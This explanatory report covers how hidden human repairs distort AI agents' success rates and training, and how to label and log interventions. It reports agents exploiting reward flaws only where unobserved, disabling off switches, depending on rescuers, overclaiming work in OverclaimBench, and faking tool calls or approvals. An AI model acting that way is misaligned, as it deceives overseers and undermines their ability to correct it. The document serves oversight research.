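Reinforcement learning creates a different problem, because a hidden repair can earn the agent a reward for work it didn't attempt. Suppose a run that ends in success earns 1. Attempting the difficult step costs the agent c, perhaps because the developer penalises long runs, and succeeds with probability q. If the agent fails or simply stops, a human repairs the run with probability r and it counts as a success. The expected rewards are:

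Attempt: q + (1 − q)r − c

Stop: r

Suppose a completed task earns a reward of 1, whether or not a human repaired it. Attempting the task is better than stopping only if q(1 − r) > c, where q is the agent's chance of succeeding unaided, r is the chance that a supervisor repairs a failure, and c is the penalty for trying. With q = 0.6 and c = 0.1, if nobody rescues the agent, its expected reward is 0.5 for trying and 0 for stopping, so it tries. When supervisors repair 90% of failures, the expected rewards are 0.86 and 0.90, so it stops. The agent switches at a rescue rate of about 83%.

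Giving rescued runs no reward restores the agent's incentive to try. Trying is then worth q − c, or 0.5, and stopping is worth 0, whatever the rescue rate. But the developer can only withhold the reward if someone has recorded which runs were rescued.

This result comes from a model and depends on supervisors repairing skipped steps as readily as failed attempts. If they repaired 90% of failed attempts but only half of skipped steps, trying would be worth 0.86 and stopping 0.50. The agent would also have to stop early in some training runs before it could learn that doing so is worthwhile.

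Withholding reward from rescued runs has a drawback. The agent gains by trying whenever q exceeds c, even at a 15% chance of success, when most supervisors would rather it stopped and asked. A separate reward for sensible requests could help. In *Beyond Passive Critical Thinking*, the model earned 1 for a correct answer and an extra 0.5 for asking when the question lacked necessary information, and lost 0.5 for asking when nothing was missing. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* similarly scores each request during training, and reports that the improved judgement about when to ask carried over to other kinds of task.

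### Steering towards the edge of the road

Nobody seems to have tested this incentive on a language-model agent whose failures a human secretly repaired. The nearest evidence comes from simulated driving. Li, Peng and Zhou (2022), in *Efficient Learning of Safe Driving Policy via Human-AI Copilot Optimization*, trained an agent to drive while a person at a steering wheel took over when they saw danger coming. The simulator gave the agent no reward. Instead, the training algorithm learned to assign higher value to the person's actions than to the agent's whenever the person took over, and it pushed the agent towards high-value situations. It also penalized the agent for triggering a takeover, and the penalty was larger when the agent's action differed more from the person's.

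After 30,000 steps, about 8,300 of them taken by the human, the agent reached its destination in 83% of test drives on new roads without supervision. When Li and colleagues removed the penalty for takeovers, the agent drove straight towards the edge of the road and completed none of the test drives. In their explanation, it had learned to make the human take over all the time because human driving had a high estimated value.

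This shows that an agent can come to depend on a rescuer during training, but it only weakly supports the inequality above. Li and colleagues ran the version without the penalty only once, with one person, and the agent maximised an estimate of human preferences rather than a reward for the outcome. The data also included the human's interventions, so the result did not depend on hiding them.

They also tried charging a flat penalty of 1 for every takeover, and the agent never left its starting point. People react late, so the penalty often fell on an action that was already correcting the mistake. A developer who penalized every recorded intervention on a booking app might likewise get an agent that avoids acting. Withholding the reward for a rescued run is gentler, because the agent loses only credit it hadn't earned.

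Another way to prevent dependence is to withdraw the help gradually. In *EAPO*, Song, Ma and colleagues (2025) trained a small language model on mathematics problems and let it consult a larger one. At training step s, each of the larger model's replies reached the small model with probability 1/s, which is 1% by step 100. In tests without any help, the small model averaged 64.1% on three sets of competition problems, against 59.2% for a version that had trained alone. The comparison doesn't show whether permanent help would have made the small model dependent, and the helper was another model rather than a person.

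### Which algorithms adapt to a supervisor

Whether an agent learns to exploit or avoid its supervisor depends partly on the learning algorithm. *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) starts from the Markov decision process, the standard model of reinforcement learning. This model consists of states, actions, the probabilities of moving between states, rewards, and a discount factor γ that makes later rewards count for less. The agent's policy, π, gives the probability of each action in each state, and the environment carries out whatever action the agent picks.

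Langlois and Everitt add one more element:

P_A(a | π, s)

In a modified-action Markov decision process, P_A is the probability that action a actually happens in state s when the agent has policy π. It matches the policy unless a supervisor overrides some of the agent's actions. Because P_A can depend on the whole policy, the model also covers a supervisor who inspects the agent before letting it act.

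Many algorithms learn by estimating Q(s, a), the total future reward after action a in state s. After each step, they move the estimate closer to R + γQ(s′, a′), where R is the reward just received, s′ is the next state and a′ is an action there. The choice of a′ turns out to matter a great deal:

- Q-learning uses the action with the highest estimated value.
- Virtual Sarsa draws an action from the agent's own policy.
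- Empirical Sarsa uses the action that really happens next, including any override.
- Evolution strategies estimate no Q at all. They try many variants of the policy and favour those that collect the most reward.

Langlois and Everitt prove that Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa learn the policy that would be best without a supervisor, provided that training keeps covering every action in every state. If Empirical Sarsa settles on a policy, that policy accounts for overrides at later steps but ignores them at the current step. An evolution strategy that finds the policy with the highest reward adapts fully to overrides. *Discovering Agents* (2022) likewise concludes that an agent that ignores the override mechanism will generally earn less reward than it could.

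The experiments tested the four algorithms in three small artificial worlds. In the first, the agent chooses between a simulated task and a real one. Completing the task as intended earns 0 points in the simulation and 2 in reality, and exploiting a flaw in the reward earns one point more in each. If the agent picks the real task, a supervisor first checks what the agent would do in the simulation. If the agent would exploit the flaw there, the supervisor aborts the real task and the agent loses 3 points. In the second world, a supervisor may stop the agent on its way to a goal unless the agent first disables an off switch. In the third, a bottle of whisky gives a small reward but makes many of the agent's later moves random.

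| Algorithm | Task chosen | In the simulation | In the real task | Disables the switch? | Drinks the whisky? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | Real | Exploits | Exploits | No | Yes |
| Virtual Sarsa | Real | Exploits | Exploits | No | Yes |
| Empirical Sarsa | Simulated | Exploits | Exploits | Yes | No |
| Evolution strategy | Real | Honest | Exploits | Yes | No |

The evolution strategy earned the most in the first world by behaving well only where the supervisor was looking. Q-learning earned very little because the supervisor kept catching it. Langlois and Everitt argue that the Q-learning agent may still be preferable, since its failures make the flaw in the reward obvious. None of the algorithms both left the switch alone and avoided the whisky.

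These results assume that the algorithm receives the action that was actually taken. Langlois and Everitt note that if it receives the agent's original choice instead, Q-learning treats the override as part of how the world works and learns to account for it. A hidden rescue edit produces this kind of record, with the agent's choice in place of the supervisor's. Suppose the agent stops and the supervisor enters the database address, which makes the page work. Q-learning would credit the working page to entering the address if the log showed the edit, but it credits stopping if the edit is hidden. An algorithm that would have ignored open supervision could therefore learn to stop early.

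That last step is an inference from their analysis, which they tested on toy problems, not language models. Reinforcement learning for language models often scores a whole run by its outcome, as evolution strategies do, so it would probably respond to hidden repairs too.

### Learning from corrections that carry a label

A human repair can be very good training data when the record identifies it as a repair. It shows what to do in a situation the agent got itself into, which an expert's flawless demonstration never covers. An agent trained only on flawless demonstrations can make a small mistake, end up in an unfamiliar situation and then make a larger mistake.

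An earlier method, DAgger, dealt with this by letting the learner act while an expert supplied the correct actions. At each moment, a weighted coin toss decided whose action took effect, which could make a car's steering seem to lag and spoil the human's driving. Kelly and colleagues gave the human control over the switch and called their version HG-DAgger, for "human-gated":

1. A person drives and the system records 10,000 actions. Training on them produces a first policy.
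2. The policy drives until the person judges the situation unsafe and takes over by turning the wheel.
3. The person steers back to safety and presses a button to return control. Only the steps under human control enter the training data.
4. After about 2,000 new human actions, the researchers retrain the policy on everything collected so far and return to step 2. They did this five times.

Kelly and colleagues tested the result in a real car that had to weave between simulated parked cars. HG-DAgger had no collisions and never left the road. DAgger had one collision and left the road once, while a policy trained on the same number of ordinary demonstrations had one collision and left the road six times. The test covered only five arrangements of obstacles, and the researchers warn against drawing strong conclusions from it. When Li and colleagues ran HG-DAgger in their own simulator, it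 completed 4% of test drives. A variant that gave the human's actions more weight completed 64%. They ran each only once, but the gap suggests that labelling the corrections isn't enough and that training should also give them more weight.

HG-DAgger discards the agent's steps before a takeover, but these can be useful too. *RoG-DAgger* (2026) trains a driving model on the moments both before and after a takeover, with an automated expert in place of a human. Removing the earlier moments cut the success rate from 73.5% to 68.0%. For the booking app, the equivalent would be to keep the agent's upload in the record next to the repair, so that training can target the point where the agent should have opened the settings panel.

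### A robot that assembles boxes

Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025) combine human corrections with reinforcement learning in *$\pi^{*}_{0.6}$*. Their company, Physical Intelligence, builds models that turn camera images and written instructions into robot movements. The robot first attempts a task many times. In some attempts, an expert takes over by remote control to correct a mistake. People label each attempt as a success or failure.

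The researchers then train a second model to predict how many steps remain until success, with a large penalty for failed attempts. They use its predictions to judge whether each action improved the robot's prospects enough, and attach the text "Advantage: positive" or "Advantage: negative" to it. Human corrections always get the positive label. The robot's model trains on all the actions together with their labels. In use, it receives the positive label, so it produces actions like those labeled positive in training.

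A robot learning to fold and label cardboard boxes trained in rounds, each using 600 attempts without human correction and 360 with it. After two rounds, the robot completed twice as many boxes per hour and succeeded about 90% of the time at both folding and labelling. These gains don't show how much the corrections contributed. On a simpler laundry task, two rounds without corrections raised the robot's output by 50%.

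Amin and colleagues say that corrections mainly fix large mistakes, because taking over disrupts the robot and even experts do it inconsistently. That makes it questionable to label every correction as positive automatically. In *Q-OIL* (2026), eight people supervised a simulated robot, and the human's action was better than the robot's in only 52% to 70% of corrections. An alternative method, RLIF, uses the timing of the intervention rather than its content. According to *UniIntervene++* (2026), RLIF gives the robot a negative reward when a human steps in, so the human's actions need not be nearly optimal.

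The rest of a rescued attempt is harder to credit. In *Hierarchical Advantage Weighting for Online RL Fine-Tuning of VLAs*, Fang, Huang and colleagues (2026) point out that if a human saves an attempt and every step shares the credit, training reinforces the mistake that made the rescue necessary. If the attempt fails anyway, training penalises the human's good correction. They therefore divide each attempt wherever control passed between the robot and the human. Only the robot's steps after the last intervention receive the success or failure label, and the human's steps serve as examples to copy.

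Fang and colleagues tested their method on a two-armed robot that had to close a pencil pouch, put a bottle in a paper bag and pack snacks. Success rates on the three tasks started at 36%, 44% and 12%, rose to 60%, 78% and 22% after a first stage of training, and reached 92%, 88% and 38% with more. A simpler method that trained on an equal mix of demonstrations and corrections did worse than training on demonstrations alone on two of the three tasks. They didn't separately test their rule for dividing credit, so its share of the improvement is unknown.

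Software agents can also learn from runs that another model or a person finishes. In *Imitation Learning for Multi-turn LM Agents via On-policy Expert Corrections* (2025), a weaker language model starts a task and a stronger one finishes it, which produces examples of recovery from the weaker model's mistakes. A supervisor who finishes an agent's work produces the same kind of example, and a developer can use it for training if the log shows where the human took over.

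## Labelling outcomes as blocked, approved or edited

Developers need to know which runs contain a human repair before they can learn from it or exclude it from a success rate. The booking app's supervisor used the same phrase, "completed by the agent", for websites that worked straight away and those that worked only after a human fixed them.

A simple convention would give the supervisor two choices at every review point, meaning any moment when the agent waits for a human decision or hands over its work. The supervisor could approve the work unchanged, or mark it as blocked and give a reason. Supervisors could still edit the work, but not as part of an approval. The log would record each edit as a separate step under the supervisor's name, and the run would no longer count as unaided.

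This rule is a synthesis, and no published standard seems to state it in this form. However, approval software already makes the rule's main distinction by treating approving an action and changing it as different decisions.

### Six labels for a run

Two labels are too few to describe a whole run, because an agent that stops and reports a missing password would get the same label as one that announces a finished website that doesn't work. The false announcement is more worrying, because without a supervisor it would have gone straight to the client. A fuller set of labels keeps "blocked" for agents that stop and uses "rejected" for bad work presented as finished.

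The table applies six labels to two versions of the booking-app job. In one, the agent's instructions don't include the database password. In the other, the app must charge a 20% deposit, but it charges $24 instead of $40 for two treatments costing $80 and $120 because the formula leaves out the cheaper one.

| Label | Meaning | Missing password | Wrong deposit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completed unaided | The agent finished with no human input, and a check confirmed the result | The agent finds the password in a project file that it may read | The agent's own test exposes the error, and the agent corrects it |
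| Approved | A human accepted the work without changing it | The supervisor lets the agent use the password it found | The supervisor checks the corrected deposit and accepts the app |
| Edited | A human supplied or changed part of the work | The supervisor types the password into the settings panel | The supervisor corrects the formula |
| Blocked | The agent stopped at a step it could not complete | The agent reports that it has no password and stops | The agent sees that the total is wrong, can't find the cause and stops |
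| Rejected | A human refused work that the agent presented as finished | The agent announces a website that can't reach its database | The supervisor sees the $24 and refuses the app |
| Abandoned | The run ended with neither a result nor a decision | The agent repeats the same failed login until its time runs out | The practice cancels the order during testing |

Sometimes two labels seem to fit. If the supervisor corrects the formula and then approves the app, the run is labelled edited, because otherwise supervisors could approve their own repairs as the agent's work. The record should also show whether the final app worked, since some edited runs fail anyway.

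The reason for a block matters as much as the label, because "Blocked: no password" can describe two different situations. If nobody gave the agent the password and it had no way to find it, it was right to stop, and the fair response is to supply the password and start again. If the agent had the password and lost track of it, as happened with the login details in the App Store experiment, the block is evidence about the agent's ability.

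Edits also differ in who initiates them. *ProSoftArena* (2026), a test of agents in professional software, distinguishes two kinds of help. In the first, a human expert watches the agent and takes control after a serious mistake. In the second, the agent requests help, giving its reason and the exact action it needs. Both count as edits because the expert performs the action, but only in the second has the agent recognised its own limits.

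In the earlier example of 100 booking apps, the agent completed 40 alone and supervisors repaired 30. With labels, the report might list 25 runs as completed unaided, 15 as approved, 30 as edited, 18 as blocked, 8 as rejected and 4 as abandoned. A client who only wants working apps can count the unaided, approved and edited runs and get 70%. A manager who is thinking of removing the supervisors would leave out the edited runs and get 40%.

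### Rejecting until one attempt is right

The 15 approved runs belong in the 40% only if the supervisor accepted the agent's first version each time. Suppose an agent gets the deposit formula right in 30% of attempts, and the supervisor rejects wrong versions until a right one appears, up to a limit of five attempts. The chance of getting a right version within five attempts is 1 − 0.7⁵, or 83%. "Approved" is an accurate label for all the successful runs because the supervisor never edits the formula, but the reported success rate is nearly three times the agent's success rate on a single attempt.

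An analyst can correct for this if the rejections are on record. Over 100 such runs, the supervisor would approve about 83 versions and reject about 194, so the agent would get about 83 of 277 attempts right, or 30%. The analyst could not calculate this rate from the approvals alone.

These figures assume that the attempts are independent and that the supervisor recognises every wrong formula. An agent that makes the same mistake every time gains nothing from another attempt. A supervisor who lets through one wrong formula in ten would approve 90% of the runs, but only 73% would have the right deposit. Careless reviewing would raise the headline rate while making the apps worse.

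Rejections often contain advice, too. If a reviewer writes "no, you left out the cheaper treatment" instead of just "no", the agent has much less to do to find the fault. Its next attempt then probably has a better than 30% chance of success, so the log needs to include the wording of each rejection as well as the number of rejections.

Advice may be the most common form of help. *Atria Dawn* (2026) reports on 588 tasks for which people working with agents recalled the most serious difficulty and how they got past it. Humans intervened in 76.0% of the tasks, and agents recovered on their own in 23.0%. The human mostly added context or clarified the requirements (35.2%), or diagnosed the problem or changed the method (34.7%). Partial edits (3.2%) and takeovers (0.7%) were rare, so a log of edits alone would miss nearly all of this help.

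The figure of 3% or 4% covers only one remembered difficulty per task, so it doesn't measure how many tasks humans edited. The same study looked at what happened to the agents' main output in 627 tasks. People or agents substantially revised 354 of these outputs, and a human directly edited about 68 of those (19.2%), or 11% of the 627.

### What approval software records

Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's evaluation software, can hold each of an agent's tool calls until a reviewer decides what to do with it. UK AISI's *Tool Approval* lists five possible decisions. LangChain is a set of software tools for building agents, and its *Human-in-the-loop* describes four such decisions.

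| What the reviewer does | Inspect | LangChain | Effect on the run's label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs the call as proposed | Approve | Approve | Approved, if nobody changes anything else |
| Changes the call, then runs it | Modify | Edit | Edited |
| Refuses the call and tells the agent | Reject | Reject | None yet, but the rejection counts |
| Answers in place of the tool | None | Respond | Edited if the human did the step, or a hint if the human answered a question |
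| Passes the call to another reviewer | Escalate | None | None yet |
| Ends the run | Terminate | None | Blocked, rejected or abandoned, depending on the reason |

Neither tool has a "blocked" option. The nearest equivalents are terminating the run in Inspect and leaving a LangChain request unanswered, which keeps it pending. Inspect's approval record can include an explanation, but this is optional according to UK AISI's *inspect_ai.approval*, so a team that wants a reason for every block would have to require one.

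When a reviewer changes a tool call, Inspect logs the call the agent proposed, the replacement and the arguments that finally ran. But Inspect's built-in prompt for human reviewers doesn't offer a "modify" option, so a team that wants one must write its own approval program. That program can change a call's arguments but can't substitute a different tool. A supervisor who finds this inconvenient may instead fix a file in another window, where the approval log won't capture the change.

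An Inspect log can include approvals for tool calls that never ran, so counting approvals can overstate what an agent did. This happens with agents that run their own tools and only send their proposals through Inspect. If such an agent proposes several calls together and a reviewer rejects one, Inspect discards them all, including any already recorded as approved. Inspect also ends these agents' runs after three rejected responses in a row. In the deposit example, that rule would limit the headline rate to 66%.

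In LangChain's "per-call" mode, which asks a reviewer about each tool call separately, the agent's original request stays in the transcript even if the reviewer changes it. The result begins with a note that a human reviewer replaced the call, followed by the arguments actually used. In LangChain's example, the agent asks to write a file called "orders_archive.csv" and the reviewer changes the name and folder. Developers can switch the note off, in which case the transcript would show a request for one file and a result for another, with no explanation. LangChain documents the note only for per-call mode, which isn't yet the default.

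A "respond" decision can hide more, because it skips the tool and sends the human's message to the agent as a successful result. LangChain intends it for tools used to ask the user a question, but one of its examples uses it to answer a request to save a file: "Saved orders_archive.csv to the shared drive myself." Only the word "myself" in that message shows that the human did the step. If a supervisor connected a database by hand and responded "Database connected", the agent's call would appear to have worked.

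Both tools also pass the reviewer's explanation for a rejection to the agent. One of LangChain's sample rejections reads "Write to the archive/ folder instead", which gives the agent the whole correction. It would look the same as a bare "no" in a simple count of rejections.

### Continuing after a block

Stopping at "blocked" can seem wasteful. If an agent has no database password at step 3 of 20, nobody finds out whether it could have done the other 17 steps, and the dental practice gets no website. The team can avoid most of this waste by continuing on a separate branch:

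1. The supervisor marks the run as blocked, gives the reason and saves its current state, including the files and the server.
2. The supervisor makes a copy, labels it "assisted" and supplies the missing step there.
3. The agent continues from the copy, and the supervisor logs any further help on the same branch.
4. The team reports both results. The original run stays blocked even if the branch succeeds.

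Suppose 40 of 100 runs finish unaided, the other 60 stop at the database, and 54 of the 60 assisted branches then finish. The team can report a success rate of 40% without help and 94% with one human step. It also learns that the agent would avoid most of its failures if it could connect the database itself.

Parts of this procedure already exist. LangChain saves an agent's state whenever the agent pauses for review, so the run can resume later. In *ProSoftArena*, the expert returns control after a takeover and the agent continues from the changed state. Feng and colleagues propose an assisted evaluation that instead restarts the tasks for each level of help.

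Saving the agent's state doesn't preserve the outside world. A login code may expire before the branch starts, and the agent can't unsend an email. The more a task depends on other people or companies, the less a branch shows about how the original run would have continued.

A supervisor can also get past a block by making the task smaller. In an example from Feng and colleagues, a research agent can't read an article behind a paywall, and the user lets it skip the article. The user hasn't done any of the agent's work but has made the task easier, so the record should show that the agent's success applies to the reduced task.

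Copying the whole run is excessive for a two-minute fix to a client's website. The supervisor can make the fix in place and label the run as edited. It's still better to wait until the agent stops or hands over its work, unless waiting could cause harm. Agents in *Atria Dawn* got past the worst difficulty alone in almost a quarter of tasks, so a supervisor who steps in at the first sign of trouble will edit some runs that the agent would have recovered by itself.

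### Why the agent can't set its own label

It would be easy to let the agent choose the label at the end of each run. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) tested how well agents' final reports match their work. Its benchmark, OverclaimBench, has five tasks, such as auditing the security of a billing service or checking a collection of mathematical proofs. In each task, the agent must review between 100 and 519 files, write a one-page brief and explain how it scoped the review.

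The researchers did not break any tools or withhold any files. They kept each collection small enough to fit in the working memory of all the commercial models they tested. They counted a file as touched if at least one line unique to it appeared in the results of the agent's tool calls. Another AI model then compared the agent's report with the list of touched files.

Twelve models made 1,140 runs, and in 67.9% of them the agent left at least one file untouched. In these 774 incomplete reviews, the agent falsely claimed full coverage in 52.8%, did not mention the gap in 27.5% and admitted it in 19.6%. The share of incomplete reviews that misled the reader, by a false claim or by silence, ranged from 59% for Claude Opus 5 to 96% for GPT-5.6-luna. A team that labelled every run as complete unless the agent admitted a gap would have recorded 87% of runs as complete, although the agent touched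 every file in only 32%. Even 32% is too high, because in about one in six of those runs the agent read less than half of the lines.

The researchers had also planted between one and four defects in each collection. Agents that falsely claimed a full review missed 58.2% of them, compared with 32.4% for agents that touched every file. Agents that admitted a gap missed 76.8%, but their readers knew the review was unfinished.

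An agent can read a file without checking it honestly. When Smyth and colleagues gave a model a single proof with a faulty step, in some runs the model approved the proof, rewrote the step correctly in its report and claimed to have checked every line. They suggest that the model may have recognised a familiar argument and reconstructed it without checking what was on the page. An agent reviewing its own deposit formula could similarly describe the formula it expected to find.

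These rates don't apply to agents' work in general. Smyth and colleagues made the collections large and scattered the evidence across files, partly because simpler collections did not reliably produce the behaviour. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* examined 8,600 real coding sessions and found severe misrepresentation of success in around 2% of them. That figure is the share of all sessions with a severe case, whereas OverclaimBench's 80% is the share of incomplete reviews with any misleading report. Some agents in the real sessions falsely claimed that AI reviewers had approved their work, so an agent can also invent an "approved" label.

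Training has not yet solved this problem. According to Smyth and colleagues, OpenAI reported that it reduced false claims by o3 when it gave the model impossible tasks and rewarded it for admitting failure. The newer GPT-5.6 models still misled the reader in 93.6% of their incomplete reviews. Because no human helped with the runs, OverclaimBench doesn't test whether agents disclose human repairs, and an agent can't disclose a repair it never saw.

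The label "completed unaided" therefore needs evidence from outside the agent's report, such as a working test booking and a transcript that the agent can't alter. Agents sometimes tamper with transcripts. Smyth and colleagues cite METR's finding of clear signs of faked tool calls in at least 96 of roughly 1,300 transcripts from the OpenAI agents that broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July.

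An agent's claim that it is blocked is also worth checking, because an agent that has learned to expect a rescue may stop early. The check is usually quick. If the agent says it can't find a password, for example, the supervisor only has to look in the places the agent could have searched.

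## What a record of human interventions must contain

The label "edited" applies whether a person added one missing setting or rewrote the app. People who calculate success rates, plan supervision or choose training examples need to know more about each intervention. The table lists the questions they are likely to ask, with answers for the booking app's missing database address.

| Question | Sample entry |
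|---|---|
| Which run was it? | Run 18, by version 3 of the agent |
| What was the agent's job? | To write the booking app and put a working copy online |
| Who acted? | Supervisor B, a human |
| When? | 12 May, 14:09 to 14:11 |
| At which step? | After the upload, the last step in the agent's transcript |
| What was the state before? | The database address was blank in the server's settings, and the live booking page showed an error |
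| What changed? | Supervisor B entered the address by hand and restarted the server |
| What was the state after? | The setting held an address (withheld because it includes a password), and a test booking worked |
| Why did the human step in? | The page could not reach its database |
| Did the agent ask for help? | No, it reported the job as finished |
| Was the obstacle incidental? | No, the agent had created the database and could open the settings panel |

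Software could fill in much of this record. The transcript already contains the run, the agent's version and its last step, and many servers can log when a setting changes. The state before the repair is the most urgent to save because the repair destroys it. Once the address is in place, nobody can tell from the website that it was ever missing.

People can disagree about whether an obstacle was incidental, so the entry also gives the facts behind that judgment. A reader who thinks the agent should not have had to use a settings panel can then reclassify the edit, as readers of the App Store experiment can reclassify the crash.

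A run with no interventions also needs an entry, with the name of the person who vouches for it, because a reader can't tell from a blank form whether nobody helped the agent or nobody filled in the form.

Fixed questions probably work better than a general request to disclose any help. Mohapatra and Pruthi (2026), in *Expectations and Practices around AI Disclosure in CS Research*, studied the reverse situation, in which researchers disclose help from AI. The 109 computer scientists they surveyed consistently expected authors to declare that they take responsibility for AI-assisted work. But among 13,867 disclosure statements, 98% of those at one conference and 77% at another lacked this declaration. Authors most often disclosed that AI had polished their text or edited their code, which the survey participants considered less important. The policies of the four major computing societies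 didn't specify which details to include, and Mohapatra and Pruthi recommend a standard template.

### Tracing a result back to its makers

The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets web standards, has a general model of provenance called PROV, with three basic parts. An entity is a thing, such as a file or a website. An activity, in W3C's definition, "occurs over a period of time and acts upon or with entities". An agent, in Dublin Core's summary of the model, bears responsibility for an activity or for the existence of an entity. A PROV agent can therefore be a person or an AI system, and the booking app has one of each.

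The Research Data Alliance's *RDA TDWG Attribution Metadata Recommendation* uses PROV to give people credit for work on research data. It links each entity to the activity that generated it, the activity to an agent, and the agent to a role. The same links, plus PROV's "used" relation, describe the booking app:

| PROV relation | First activity: upload | Second activity: repair |
|---|---|---|
| used | The app's files | The broken website and the database address |
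| wasGeneratedBy (reversed) | The broken website | The working website |
| wasAssociatedWith | The AI agent | Supervisor B |
| hadRole | Builder | Editor |
| Date and time | 12 May, 14:02 | 12 May, 14:09 |

A reader can follow the record's links back from the working website to Supervisor B's repair, and from there to the broken website that the AI agent had uploaded. The weekly report's entry, "completed by the agent", connects the agent to the working website but omits the repair.

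PROV also distinguishes doing the work from being responsible for it. Because the AI agent acts on the supervisor's behalf, the supervisor keeps some responsibility for the outcome under W3C's definition. The supervisor can therefore be responsible for the entire website even though the AI agent built nearly all of it.

These relations describe only what happened, so the record must also include the instruction given to the agent. Whether the repair was a rescue edit depends on what the agent was supposed to do.

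### What code repositories record

Software projects already keep detailed histories. In Git, the most common system for this, a developer or tool can end a commit's message with a trailer, a line in a fixed format. A trailer that begins "Co-authored-by:" can name an agent as one of the commit's authors.

Trailers apply to a whole commit. If an agent writes 200 lines and a supervisor corrects one of them before committing, the trailer can name both but can't show who wrote the correction. Many developers also squash their commits, merging several into one before adding them to the project's main history. Suppose an agent makes four commits and the supervisor makes a fifth that fixes the deposit formula. After squashing, the main history contains one commit, with no separate entry for the repair. Some agents leave no trailer at all, as researchers found when they tried to trace Codex's work.

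Git's "blame" command finds the last commit that changed a given line, but as Thoughtworks' *Agent Trace* (2026) points out, it doesn't show whether a human, an AI or both made the change. Cursor, which makes a code editor with built-in agents, has proposed a format intended to fill this gap, also called *Agent Trace* (2026). It published version 0.1.0 in January as a request for comments. Cognition's *Agent Trace* (2026) lists Cloudflare, Vercel and Google's coding agent Jules among the format's supporters.

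An Agent Trace record lists files and, within each file, ranges of lines. It can label the contributor of each range as human, AI, mixed or unknown. It can also name the model and link to the conversation that produced the code. To find out who wrote line 50, a reader uses blame to find the commit that last changed it, then finds the range containing line 50 in that commit's trace record. For the deposit formula, the record might assign line 50 to a human and the other 199 lines to the agent.

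This is much better than a trailer, but several gaps remain:

- "Mixed" covers both human-edited AI output and AI-edited human code. A changed digit and a nearly complete rewrite can get the same label.
- The contributor is optional, so a valid record can list line ranges without crediting anyone.
- Squashing creates a new commit with a new identifier, while the trace records still point to the old ones. Cursor leaves it to each tool to handle merges and rebases (a rebase moves commits to a new starting point). An optional fingerprint of the lines may help a tool to match them up again.
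- No standard field gives the reason for an edit or whether the agent asked for help, although a company can add its own fields.

The format is also unfinished in small ways. Its published examples give the version as "0.1.0", which is invalid under the format's own rules for that field.

A bigger problem for the booking app is that the supervisor entered the database address in a settings panel on the server, outside the repository. A flawless Agent Trace record would correctly attribute every line of the app's code to the AI agent, but a reader could still wrongly conclude that the agent had put the app online.

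A record of the whole session could cover interventions such as a supervisor's change to the server. *draft-birkholz-verifiable-agent-conversations* (Birkholz and Heldt, 2026) combines a record of who produced which code with a replayable log of how they produced it. The log has four types of entry: messages, tool calls, reasoning and events. The server change could presumably be logged as an event, if someone or something reports it.

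### DeepMind's interaction cards

A full session log can run to thousands of lines, and few managers or journalists will read it. In *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research*, Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind propose a short summary called a Human-AI Interaction Card. They work on Aletheia, the system whose First Proof entries came up earlier. The card lists the main exchanges in order, labels each as the work of a human or a named AI system, and ends with a link to the raw prompts and outputs.

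The following card, with its entries shortened and reworded, is for a paper by Lee and Seo about independent sets, which are groups of points in a network with no two directly connected:

| Contributor | Contribution |
|---|---|
| Human | Asks for a proof of an inequality about independent sets |
| Gemini 3 Deep Think | Gives a fully correct solution |
| Human | Asks about a harder extension |
| Aletheia | Gives an outline of a proof, with the crucial ideas and several key lemmas |
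| Human | Works out the details and devises new, simpler proofs |

A transcript could easily lack the information in the last row. Lee and Seo turned Aletheia's outline into a rigorous proof themselves, and in places they kept only its statements and proved them independently. If they did this on paper, the log of the AI session would end with the outline. Someone comparing that log with the published paper could see that a gap had been closed but would have to guess who closed it.

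The card has no row for choosing among outputs. According to a footnote in the paper, the authors also gave the harder question to other models and found only Aletheia's answer useful. The card also lists Gemini 3 Deep Think as the source of the first proof, whereas the main text lists Gemini 2.5 Deep Think. A reader would need the raw logs to find out which is correct and how much of the answer a prompt gave away.

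Another card covers a paper that grew out of one of Paul Erdős's problems. It summarizes the interaction in five rows, but elsewhere Feng, Trinh and colleagues describe that interaction as "too messy to replicate exactly". They acknowledge that the template won't suit every project. At a minimum, they suggest publishing the most important raw prompts and outputs when AI contributed something essential to a result. Authors would still decide which prompts and outputs are important.

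They also propose three levels of autonomy, which are primarily human, collaborative and essentially autonomous. They rate their solutions to several Erdős problems as essentially autonomous because people only corrected "minor inaccuracies" in them. Those corrections may well have been trivial, but they were edits, and a reader who saw only the rating would not know about them.

A card or transcript of a successful project doesn't show how many other projects failed. Aletheia attempted 700 Erdős problems and gave meaningfully correct answers to 13. DeepMind published these totals, which readers need to interpret the card for any one success.

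*A First Proof Sprint* (2026) offers something between a card and a transcript. It documents a 48-hour attempt at the First Proof problems by one person, two copies of Claude and a Codex agent that checked their work. It combines excerpts from the person's prompts, Codex's output files and commit messages with notes on when the strategy changed. In one early prompt, the person suggests using two mathematical reference websites. A card would probably omit this small hint, and readers would struggle to find it in a full transcript.

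### Making later changes visible

The supervisor in the booking case could write an honest entry in May and delete it in June, before the manager counts the successes. A chained log makes this detectable. It relies on a hash function, H, which turns a text of any length into a short fingerprint. The same text always gives the same fingerprint, and with a secure hash function it is practically impossible to find a different text that matches. Each entry's fingerprint also depends on the one before it:

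h_i = H(h_(i−1), e_i)

Here e_i is the text of entry i, h_i is its fingerprint, and h_0 is an agreed starting value. The table shows three entries with invented four-character fingerprints (real ones are much longer). In the last column, someone has changed entry 2 to "Agent enters the database address".

| i | Entry | Original fingerprint | Fingerprint after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14:02: agent uploads the app and reports it finished | 7c1e | 7c1e |
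| 2 | 14:09: Supervisor B enters the database address | b94d | 03fa |
| 3 | 14:11: test booking works | 52a8 | e617 |

Entry 3's text is unchanged, but its fingerprint is different because it depends on entry 2's. Deleting entry 2 would also change entry 3's fingerprint. Anyone who kept a copy of 52a8 can recalculate the chain and discover that someone has altered the log.

The copy must be kept where the supervisor can't alter it. Someone who controls the entire log can change an entry, recalculate every later fingerprint and produce a chain that looks intact. If the team emails the latest fingerprint to the client each evening, the supervisor can't rewrite earlier days without risking a mismatch with the client's copy. The fingerprint function must also resist forgery. The example fingerprints in Agent Trace use murmur3, which is fast and useful for finding code that has moved but isn't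 designed for that purpose.

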